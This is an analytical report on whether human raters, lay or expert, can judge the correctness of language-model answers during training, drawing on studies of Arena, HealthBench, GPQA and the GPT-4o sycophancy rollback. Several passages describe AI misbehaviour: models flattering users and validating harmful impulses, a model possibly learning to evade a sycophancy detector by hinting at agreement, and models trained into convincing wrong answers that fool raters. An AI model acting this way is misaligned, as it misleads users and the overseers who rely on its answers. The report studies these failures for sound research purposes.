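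Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. The second reason should matter most when the same person asks the question and rates the answers, as with Arena and ChatGPT's thumbs buttons, because their mistake then affects both. If Shapira and colleagues are right, having the asker rate the answers is a weakness when the question contains a mistake, although people who trust votes in aggregate count it as a strength. Shapira and colleagues haven't yet tested this idea.

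One proposal is to subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the answer endorses a user's false belief, and it includes a calculation of the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The developer would need software that reliably detects such answers, and a model in training might learn to evade detection, for example by only hinting at agreement.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

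On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional training signal. OpenAI says the clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that adding them, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

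OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with and without the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is uncertain. In its first, more general statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who had worked at OpenAI, said that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

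OpenAI's checks before launch failed for the reason Ziegler and colleagues had given in 2019. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But similar users' clicks had helped train the model, so their approval couldn't show whether training on those clicks had rewarded the wrong behavior. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive user results. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy and block launches over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

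The episode is strong evidence that users can like a model that serves them badly. It is weaker evidence about factual accuracy, because OpenAI's account concerns flattery and emotional validation and gives no figures for false claims.

### Tuning a model for Arena

Companies can also raise their ratings by choosing which model to submit. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customized for human preference entered Arena's ranking in second place, with 1,417 points. It wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. The version that Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

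The two versions came from the same family and probably contained much the same facts, so the gap between their rankings is good evidence that a company can gain many places without adding factual knowledge to its model. The gap doesn't show that the customized version was less accurate, because neither ranking measured accuracy.

Meta also tested the 27 private versions reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. LMArena replied that the benefit of such testing fades with new votes, which is right if the versions' scores differ only by luck. If a company enters many copies of the same model, one will score highest by chance, and its score will later fall back.

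When versions truly differ in their appeal to voters, the best one keeps its lead however many votes come in. Suppose 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points in true appeal. The best of them will on average be about 40 points above the mean. If appeal has a correlation of only 0.2 with accuracy, that version will on average be just 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on data from Arena. When the share of Arena data in the training mix increased from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The objection is fair with respect to Arena's own ranking. The experiment also can't show whether the model made fewer errors, because a win on ArenaHard means only that the judge preferred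 an answer.

### When training on ratings improves accuracy

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-known example of a model that made fewer errors after training on ratings. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 first on answers contractors wrote, and then on contractors' rankings of the model's own answers. On tasks such as summarizing, where the model had to use only material from the request, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA's questions about twice as often.

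Training on rankings may not be the reason the final model invented information less often than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also measured a version trained only on the contractors' written answers, and it invented information less often than the final model did. The written answers could therefore account for the whole improvement, and the later training on rankings may have undone part of it, although raters preferred the final model.

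OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also reports mixed results from training that included RLHF. GPT-4 did much better on TruthfulQA afterward, but the probabilities it assigned to its answers on a multiple-choice exam became a worse guide to whether they were right.

Training on ratings is more likely to improve accuracy when raters can find errors easily. InstructGPT's raters had the source material in the request, and WebGPT's raters had quotations beside each answer. Neither arrangement guarantees that raters will catch errors, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed most misstatements of material they had been given.

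For training on ratings to improve accuracy, the model also has to be capable of giving the right answer. In the reading experiment that Chandna and colleagues repeated, accuracy rose substantially with the same kind of training on Arena votes when the model could read the whole passage, but hardly at all when it could not. Training can make a right answer more common if the model already gives it some of the time and the reward model can recognize it. When the model doesn't know the answer and can't look it up, raters can still reward it for sounding sure.

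Developers can lower the risk by collecting new ratings as the model changes. A reward model trained only on early answers has no examples of the kinds of error that the model makes later. Ziegler and colleagues compared training with and without new ratings on summaries of Reddit posts. Workers preferred the model trained with new ratings 71% of the time, and the researchers noticed that the other model's summaries were often inaccurate. New ratings can correct a reward model that predicts raters' preferences poorly, but raters will approve a well-hidden error in the new answers as readily as in the old ones.

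Most developers also limit how far a model may move from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues did this by subtracting from the score a penalty that grew as the model's answers became less typical of the original model. In the invented example at the start of this section, such a limit would keep β near 1, where 87.7% of answers are correct, rather than letting it reach 10. But the best limit depends on how many convincing errors the model makes, which can't be learned from the ratings. A developer has to check some answers during training to see when accuracy stops rising, or use a signal that depends directly on correctness, such as a test of the finished code.

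## Which individual raters can judge correctness

Surge AI advises hiring specialists to check a model's answers during training. A specialist may differ from a leaderboard visitor in knowing the subject, having more time, and sometimes being able to turn down a question. Developers can get these advantages separately, for example by giving ordinary raters more time or letting them skip questions they can't judge.

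### Subject knowledge and search engines

The best-known comparison of experts with skilled outsiders comes from GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions and tried to make them impossible to answer with Google. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the results. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent an average of more than half an hour per question and got 34% right. People who had or were working toward a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed.

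Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% on average. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't find the answer, the non-experts found about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. Half an hour with a search engine did little to make up for not knowing the subject. But the specialists wrote the questions to produce this result, and non-experts can easily look up other facts, such as the number of Saturn's moons. GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions that developers often use to test models, exaggerates the gap further because it keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

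Judging someone else's answer is also a different task from answering the question. Seeing a proposed solution may make the rater's work easier, as with an anagram, which is easier to check than to solve, or harder, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where the trained models produced convincing arguments for wrong answers.

GPQA's non-experts would pick the right one of two answers about 56% of the time, and its experts about 77%, if seeing the answers neither helped nor misled them. These are rough estimates, because GPQA didn't ask anyone to rate AI answers. Arena's visitors chose the right answer to mathematical questions 74% of the time, so amateurs judging answers they can check may do about as well as experts judging answers to very hard questions.

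### How far physicians agree about medical answers

Developers have collected expert judgements most systematically in medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models on 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for scoring the answers. A criterion might require an answer to include advice to go to an emergency room.

Physicians also marked whether particular answers met criteria of this kind. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases were judged by two physicians each, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

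The physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, and the real disagreement rate was only a little over a third lower. If every case has one right verdict, the physicians gave the wrong one at least 11% of the time on average.

Many cases probably don't have one right verdict. By majority vote, three AI models classed about 70% of the criteria as normative, meaning that they depend on a view of what a good answer should do. Two physicians can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether an answer was cautious enough. Physicians disagreed slightly more often on more normative criteria.

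Missing information mattered more. When a question left out context or was ambiguous, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high. If they disagreed on 20% of clear questions, for example, they would disagree on about 39% of unclear ones. When the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed no more often than usual. Physicians may therefore judge better if a developer gives them more details about the patient, but Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

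Disagreement of this size is also enough to change an answer's score. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, two physicians checked answers from recent models against its criteria and agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. Their total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks.

Physicians disagree with each other about diagnoses as well as about chatbot answers. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached the same diagnosis as a reference panel or colleague in 75.3% of cases, and in only 48% of borderline cases. They also cite a study in which physicians preferred a language model's answers to clinicians' answers on most criteria. This preference is better evidence of correctness than the same preference from patients would be, but physicians' preferences can vary too. In another study they cite,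 agreement among clinicians who rated AI output was only 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Lay and clinical judgements of emotional support

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared lay raters with clinically trained ones on the same AI answers. The answers were GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. Raters looked for three kinds of behavior: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of what happened or who was to blame.

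Two people from a university's counseling program each rated 60 replies. 94 American adults without such training rated replies from the same pool, with about three raters per reply. For replies on which both trained raters agreed, the last two columns compare their rating with the majority rating of the lay raters.

| Behavior | Agreement between trained raters | Agreement between lay raters | Lay majority noticed it when present | Lay majority was right when it was absent |
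|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 86% |

The two agreement columns use different but closely related statistics, so the large gaps for soothing and reframing are probably real. The gap for endorsing is less certain because, with only 60 replies, the trained raters' agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

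Chi and colleagues conclude that lay raters have particular difficulty recognizing endorsement, because they noticed only 18 of 30 cases. The last column suggests a simpler explanation: lay raters may have recognized endorsement as well as soothing but been more reluctant to report it. They seldom claimed to see endorsement and often claimed to see soothing, so they missed more of the first and wrongly reported more of the second. The average of the two accuracy rates is about 73% for all three behaviors.

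GPT-5.6 endorsed users' views more often when it played a friend than when it played a therapist, but lay raters still rated the two almost equally helpful overall, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A company choosing between these versions by user ratings would have little reason to prefer either.

The experiment measured the quality of support, not factual accuracy. A reply can correctly endorse a user's view, for example if the user's boss did behave badly. There was no answer key, so the trained raters' shared opinion served as the standard.

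*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) reports a similar gap across a wider set of questions. Three communication experts and a larger group of crowdworkers judged 200 conversations in which one person offered another support. Across 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as whether the supporter had given practical advice (0.77), and much less about whether the supporter had communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29).

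On six of the questions, the researchers also had answers from the people who had sought support. Crowdworkers agreed with them somewhat (0.33) and experts hardly at all (0.11). The researchers point out that crowdworkers may have agreed more because both they and the people seeking support gave generous scores. Even so, the person who received a message is the best source on how it felt to read, because an expert can't learn that from knowledge of communication.

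### A little training

Companies often hire trained raters, who follow written guidelines but may not know the subject. Kumar and colleagues conclude that an hour of instruction did not close the gap between crowdworkers and experts on one set of about 50 conversations.

Trained crowdworkers agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's feelings (0.51 compared with 0.76). But their agreement with experts was higher than that between experts on whether a reply expressed warmth (0.70 compared with 0.53) and whether it showed understanding (0.37 compared with 0.29). The comparison favors the crowdworkers, because the researchers measured them against the median of three experts, which is steadier than any single expert's opinion. The untrained crowdworkers also answered different questions about other conversations, so it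 is unclear how much the hour of training contributed.

### An hour or more for each comparison

The raters in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, had both relevant knowledge and time. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. Experts in the same occupation compared work by models and by professionals without being told which was which, and spent more than an hour on each comparison.

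In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time. If every pair had a correct winner, and the experts made independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair, each expert would have picked the winner about 82% of the time. Arena's voters agreed with the Berkeley students more often than these experts agreed with each other, but the experts had a harder task, because the best models in GDPval had nearly caught up with the professionals.

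Careful checking is expensive. An expert's first review of a model's work on a task took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes for a professional to do the task from scratch, and cost $86 at typical wages. Most chatbot answers are much shorter, but having an expert open every file and repeat every calculation would probably cost a substantial fraction of what the original work would.

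The experts were still rating by preference, so their votes mixed correctness with appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest overall and did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, including correct calculations. OpenAI published this result even though it favored a competitor's model, so the result is unlikely to reflect the company's interests. A client may reasonably want an attractive slide deck as well as correct figures, but someone who used the experts' overall preferences to find the model with the fewest calculation errors could have chosen the wrong one.

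Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review cases where GPT-5 had lost to a professional. These experts preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings, called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's in most of the rest. A loss in the original vote could therefore mean a dangerous error, a less detailed report or a difference of opinion. Asking experts to name the fault, as this second round did, gives a developer much more information than another vote.

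### What paid raters have time to do

Most paid raters work under very different conditions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early ratings. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more "helpful and honest" of two replies. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They often preferred replies with broken web links, although clicking on a link is one of the easiest checks to make.

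Anthropic also didn't select its crowdworkers for accuracy. The researchers kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated messages, guessing that good writers would be good judges. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. When the researchers later checked their own judgements against the crowdworkers', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

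The reward model trained on these ratings performed well on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, choosing correctly 86% of the time. But it was confidently wrong three times, each time preferring a thorough, sophisticated but misleading reply to an admission of ignorance.

More recent accounts from paid raters suggest that many still have little time to check facts, even when they have relevant qualifications. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist describes working for an unnamed leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. Raters in that position lose money if they stop to verify a doubtful claim. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* also describes time pressure and inadequate training among data workers in the United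 States. The union has an interest in publicizing poor conditions, and one specialist's experience can't show how common such limits are.

Many of the people who refined Google's AI answers had advanced degrees but worked for an outside company, GlobalLogic. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* (2025) relays a WIRED report that more than 200 contractors, including some of these "super raters", had lost their jobs. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for the raters' employment and working conditions. A developer that leaves working conditions to a vendor may not know how long a rater had to consider a medical answer, even if it knows the rater has a PhD.

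Some raters also stop trying. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) relays interviews by 404 Media, a technology news site. One contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Contractors on OpenAI projects said colleagues were fired for using AI to do the rating. Mercor, a vendor that had employed two of the people interviewed, said it hires experts for their judgement, forbids the use of language models and removes anyone it catches using them.

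Random ratings do limited damage. If a correct answer would win 65% of careful votes, and a tenth of raters choose at random, it still wins 63.5% of all votes. Ratings copied from a chatbot are harder to correct for, because many raters may use the same chatbot and repeat its mistakes.

### Permission to decline

A rater who doesn't know the subject can help most by skipping the question. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that Google had restricted this option. GlobalLogic's raters had been free to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. The new guidelines read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field.

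Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson said the change wouldn't necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were to assess only what they understood.

This defense is reasonable if Google keeps format ratings separate from accuracy ratings and uses the notes. A person with no medical training can say whether an answer about heart drugs is readable. But if the rater gives the answer a single score, anyone who later uses that score to measure medical accuracy will mostly be measuring how readable the answer is.

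Judging by the GPQA figures, letting raters decline could make their votes much more reliable. Suppose that 1,000 raters compare a right and a wrong answer to a very hard question, 120 of them can tell which is right, and the other 880 guess. The right answer gets 560 votes, or 56%. If the 880 decline instead of guessing, the right answer gets all 120 remaining votes. The developer then needs about eight times as many raters to get the same number of votes.

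However, raters have to know when they are guessing. If only half of the 880 who are guessing decline, the right answer wins 61% of the remaining votes. Steyvers and colleagues found that people often misjudge what they know, so many raters would probably vote when they shouldn't. An option to decline is still easy to offer, and it removed most of the made-up opinions in the Cincinnati survey.

### Rankings that hold when votes disappear

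Some people say expert votes produce more dependable rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how many votes they had to remove to change the model in first place. They looked for the votes that most affected the ranking, removed them and recalculated the Bradley-Terry scores. One set of votes came from Arena and another from MT-bench, a test with 80 prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics and writing, where experts compared the answers.

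| Data | Who judged | Removals that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena | an AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench | experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| MT-bench | an AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| NBA basketball games | nobody | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |

On Arena, removing two votes swapped the ranks of two versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. A voter who clicked the wrong button could have had the same effect.

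Huang, Shen and colleagues think MT-bench was more stable because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. Their own figures suggest the experts mattered less, because MT-bench was still about 90 times as stable as Arena when an AI model did the judging. MT-bench also compared only six models, while Arena had dozens, including the two nearly identical versions of GPT-4 at the top. It takes fewer votes to reverse the ranking of two models when their scores are close.

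A ranking's stability when votes are removed is a poor measure of correctness. The NBA ranking was almost as fragile as Arena's, although nobody disputes who won the games. If two models are equally accurate, a few votes can decide which one ranks first even if every voter is right. If experts all prefer a confident model that makes more errors, that model will keep its lead even after many votes are removed. The test can help show whether a small lead on a leaderboard is meaningful, but not whether the leader gives more correct answers.

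### Where experts fail

Expertise is limited to a subject, so a cardiologist is probably a better judge of an answer about heart drugs than a dermatologist is. The evidence from HealthBench doesn't show how much better. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when they judged questions in their own specialty. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had judged, and on average only 42% of those questions came from the most common field, so they could easily have missed a real advantage. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since two dermatologists might agree about a heart drug because they share the same outdated knowledge.

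Developers can't eliminate disagreement between experts by dropping a few bad ones. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, and most of the variation depended on the particular case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the overall disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

This finding is about strictness, so it doesn't prove that all the physicians were equally accurate. Two of them could each approve 77% of answers and make very different numbers of mistakes. But research on medical reasoning suggests something similar about accuracy. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the variation in errors came from the individual questions. Success on one case is a weak guide to success on the next, so a developer will learn little about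 experts by screening them with five gold questions (questions with known answers). A longer test that covers the kinds of questions they will judge is more informative.

Time pressure can undo the benefit of knowledge, and may have done so for the programmers tested by Wen and colleagues, who had ten minutes for each program. None of these studies gave the same experts both a short and a long time to judge the same answers, so they don't show how much another ten minutes would improve accuracy. An experiment that did this would be simple, and would help developers decide whether to spend money on better-qualified raters or on more time for the raters they have.

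A developer also needs a way to handle disagreement between experts. *JHealthBench-L* used a further review to settle disagreements between its two physicians. That works well if one of them overlooked a dangerous interaction, because the reviewer can point it out. If they disagree about how cautious an answer should be, the review produces a single verdict without making it more correct. Recording each expert's reason with the verdict would let the developer distinguish these cases. The experts who write a test's answers can also be wrong, as GPQA's flawed questions show.

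The table matches each kind of rater to the judgements that the evidence supports.

| Rater | What they can judge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User who asked the question | whether the answer met their need; results they can check themselves | Arena visitors chose the right answer to mathematical questions 74% of the time (Jung and colleagues) |
| Crowdworker without special knowledge | refusals, irrelevant answers and readability; few factual errors | marked errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, where researchers found them in 20.3% (Hosking and colleagues); often preferred replies with dead links (Bai and colleagues) |
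| Trained rater without special knowledge | qualities with clear signs in the text, such as warmth | matched experts on two of three questions about empathy after an hour of training (Kumar and colleagues) |
| Skilled non-expert with time and a search engine | claims that a search can settle; little specialist reasoning | 34% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25% (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*) |
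| Expert in the subject, with enough time | specialist claims and reasoning; less reliable on borderline cases | 65% on GPQA (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*); 71% agreement on professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) |
| Expert with little time | errors that a quick test reveals | programmers with ten minutes accepted 47.9% of a trained model's wrong programs (Wen and colleagues) |
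| Expert outside their field | uncertain | no clear effect of specialty among physicians, but the test was weak (Borgohain and Mariathas) |

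## Whether groups, quality checks and AI assistance make lay raters reliable

Experts are expensive, and no developer can hire one for every subject that users ask about. A cheaper option is to keep lay raters and try to make their ratings more reliable by combining their votes, testing the raters or giving them an AI assistant.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose that an odd number of raters, n, each pick the correct one of two answers with probability p, independently of each other. The chance that the majority is right is

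P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The sum runs from k = (n + 1)/2 correct votes, the smallest majority, to k = n. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. This is the calculation behind Condorcet's reasoning about juries. The table applies it to the 65% and 44% from the earlier illustration, in which 30% of raters noticed an error and the rest judged by appearance.

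| Raters | Each is right 65% of the time | Each is right 44% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 44% |
| 11 | 85% | 34% |
| 101 | over 99% | 11% |

A developer who doesn't know which column applies can't tell whether buying more votes is helping.

Raters who all see the same polished answer don't make independent mistakes, so voting improves their accuracy less than the formula predicts. Suppose raters are right 65% of the time on average across two kinds of question. On 70% of questions, each rater is right 80% of the time. On the other 30%, the wrong answer looks better, and each rater is right only 30% of the time. A majority of 11 is then right on about 72% of questions, instead of the 85% the formula predicts. With hundreds of raters the figure falls to 70%, because the majority picks the wrong answer on almost every question where it looks better.

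Real raters of AI answers show a loss of this kind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had 475 crowdworkers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The crowdworkers could search the web. Judged against labels from more careful raters, single crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict, from an average of five or six people per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. Five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 90%, so voting produced only a little over a third of the gain expected from independence. The comparison is rough because the number of ratings per sentence varied and ties counted as "inaccurate".

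### Lay groups and professional fact-checkers

The most favorable evidence for lay groups comes from a study of news articles. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged as likely to need checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The lay raters were 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each read only the headline and opening lines of 20 articles and answered seven questions about accuracy. The researchers averaged the ratings of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

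The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. When lay raters could see who had published an article, the average rating of eight of them correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and the average rating of 22 correlated at 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude from these figures that a small lay group can match professionals.

The comparison somewhat favors the lay groups, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the three as well as they agreed with each other, the fourth's ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with the three's average. But the fact-checkers could spend up to half an hour on an article, at least in their trial round, while a lay rating took 36 seconds. Ten lay ratings cost about 90 cents.

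Individual lay raters often misjudged headlines, but averaging their ratings worked because many of their mistakes cancelled out. Keeping only the half of raters with more political knowledge, or those who did better on a test of analytical thinking, did not significantly improve the ratings from groups of 26, though it roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

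These lay raters did not search for the facts, and neither do people who rate chatbots, so searching does not explain the difference from chatbot ratings. The lay raters did have a task that suited general knowledge. Many of the headlines were implausible, and an adult who follows the news has some idea of what politicians do and which publishers invent things. A lay reader has much less to go on when judging an answer about a tax rule or a programming library, where a wrong number usually looks as plausible as the right one.

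The researchers also asked raters about accuracy, whereas preference voters choose the answer they think is better. They collected many ratings of each headline, while a pair of answers on Arena normally gets one vote. Most importantly, they knew which bias to expect and could balance it, because Democrats and Republicans lean in opposite directions on political news. Nobody has identified a group of raters who prefer plain, hesitant answers strongly enough to offset other raters' preference for confident ones.

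### Estimating raters' errors without an answer key

If some raters are better than others, their votes should count for more. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for working out who the better raters are when nobody knows the right answers. The calculation begins by treating the majority's choices as correct and scoring each rater against them. It then works out the answers again, with more weight on raters who scored well, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The full method gives each rater separate error rates for different kinds of mistake. In a simple version with two options and one accuracy p per rater, the weight of a vote is

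weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one good rater can outvote five weak ones.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl each choose between two answers to the same 100 questions.

| Who agreed | Questions |
|---|---|
| all three | 49 |
| Ana and Ben, against Carl | 33 |
| Ana and Carl, against Ben | 9 |
| Ben and Carl, against Ana | 9 |

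Ana and Ben each agreed with the majority on 91 questions and Carl on 67, which gives the first estimates of their accuracy. The next round of estimates is about 90%, 90% and 61%, and later rounds settle at 90%, 90% and 60%. If the three made their mistakes independently and were all better than chance, these final estimates would match their real accuracy rates, even though no answer key was used.

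Now suppose that Ana and Ben judge by presentation. The better-looking answer is correct on 60 questions and wrong on 40, and each of them picks it 95% of the time, whether or not it is correct. Carl looks things up and is right 95% of the time. The method's estimates reflect whatever best explains the raters' agreement, which here is appearance, so it would estimate that Ana and Ben are right 95% of the time and Carl 59%. Ana and Ben are actually right only 59% of the time, yet Carl's vote would get about an eighth of the weight of either of theirs.

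Only information from outside the votes can show that Carl is the one to trust.

### What gold questions test

Developers can estimate each rater's accuracy with gold questions, whose answers they already know. They can then use the scores to decide which raters to keep, how much to pay them and how much weight to give their ratings. But a short test measures accuracy only roughly. Suppose a developer wants raters who are right 80% of the time and sets a pass mark of 14 out of 20. About 9% of those raters will fail, and 25% of raters who are right only 60% of the time will pass.

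The choice of questions matters more than the number. Ana and Ben would pass a test in which the wrong answers are obvious nonsense. Questions that pair a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one test whether a rater can see past presentation. Five of these would be enough, because Carl would get at least four right 98% of the time, and Ana and Ben almost never would. Gold questions reduce the need for experts, but the developer still needs someone who knows the facts to write them.

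### Monitoring paid raters

Gold questions work badly for preference ratings when there is no right answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They describe a rater who judges some comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random, and ask how a company can estimate the share they judged carefully. The usual check is to have an expert redo a sample of the comparisons and count how often the expert and the rater agree.

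That check is weak where careful people disagree. If 60% of careful people prefer one answer and 40% the other, two careful people will agree only 52% of the time, while a coin-flipper will agree with either of them 50% of the time. The expert would have to redo thousands of comparisons to notice the difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking raters against themselves instead. When a pair is repeated, someone with a stable preference will usually make the same choice, while a coin-flipper will do so only half the time.

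Their argument is weakest for factual questions, where careful, knowledgeable people should agree with the expert. Repetition, like other consistency tests, also misses raters who are consistently wrong.

The same researchers studied how to pay raters based on such checks. A company that checks only a sample of ratings gets a worse result than if it could see exactly how careful each rater was. If pay rises steadily with the measured score, checking four times as many ratings cuts that loss to about a quarter. If raters get a single bonus for passing a threshold, the same increase cuts the loss only to a little under half. Both schemes reward what the check measures, so a company that pays for consistency may get consistent raters who are no more accurate.

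### Users as raters

Ordinary users are harder to monitor, because they write their own questions. As Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators*, a company can't plant gold questions in someone's conversation or ask the person to judge the same pair twice. They suggest showing users answers from two different models, A and B, one of them stronger. For a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, they assume that

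P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

μ is the share of comparisons A would win if everyone paid attention. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks A 70% of the time and a careless one 50%. A procedure like Dawid and Skene's estimates how attentive each user is, and the company trains only on attentive users' votes. Cai and Li report that filtering improved the trained models' performance.

A user's attentiveness can't be estimated from the votes alone, because the votes also depend on the difference between the models. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive if attentive users prefer A 60% of the time (μ = 0.6), or 20% attentive if A is always better. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen comparisons to fix μ, so this method also needs some outside judgement. It also needs many votes per user, but most participants on Scale AI's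 leaderboard had made three comparisons or fewer.

A more serious problem is that the formula can't account for a user who knows more than the others. Suppose A wins 70% of attentive votes because it writes more attractively, but it makes more medical mistakes than B. A nurse who notices the mistakes may pick B 60% of the time. The formula can't give A less than 50%, so the attentiveness estimate that best fits her votes is zero, and the filter would discard them.

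### Crowdworkers, coders and language models

Some researchers now ask whether lay raters are worth using when a language model can follow the same instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contained negative campaigning. They gave identical instructions to 13 language models, 165 crowdworkers and three coders. The coders were the researchers themselves, all PhD students, who had no practice round and did not discuss hard cases.

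On the seven clearer tasks, the coders' agreement with each other averaged 0.61 (1 is perfect), and their agreement with every model except the oldest was between 0.47 and 0.64. On the seven less clear tasks, the coders' agreement with each other was only 0.28, and their agreement with the same models was between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowdworkers agreed with the coders less than the models did on both kinds of task.

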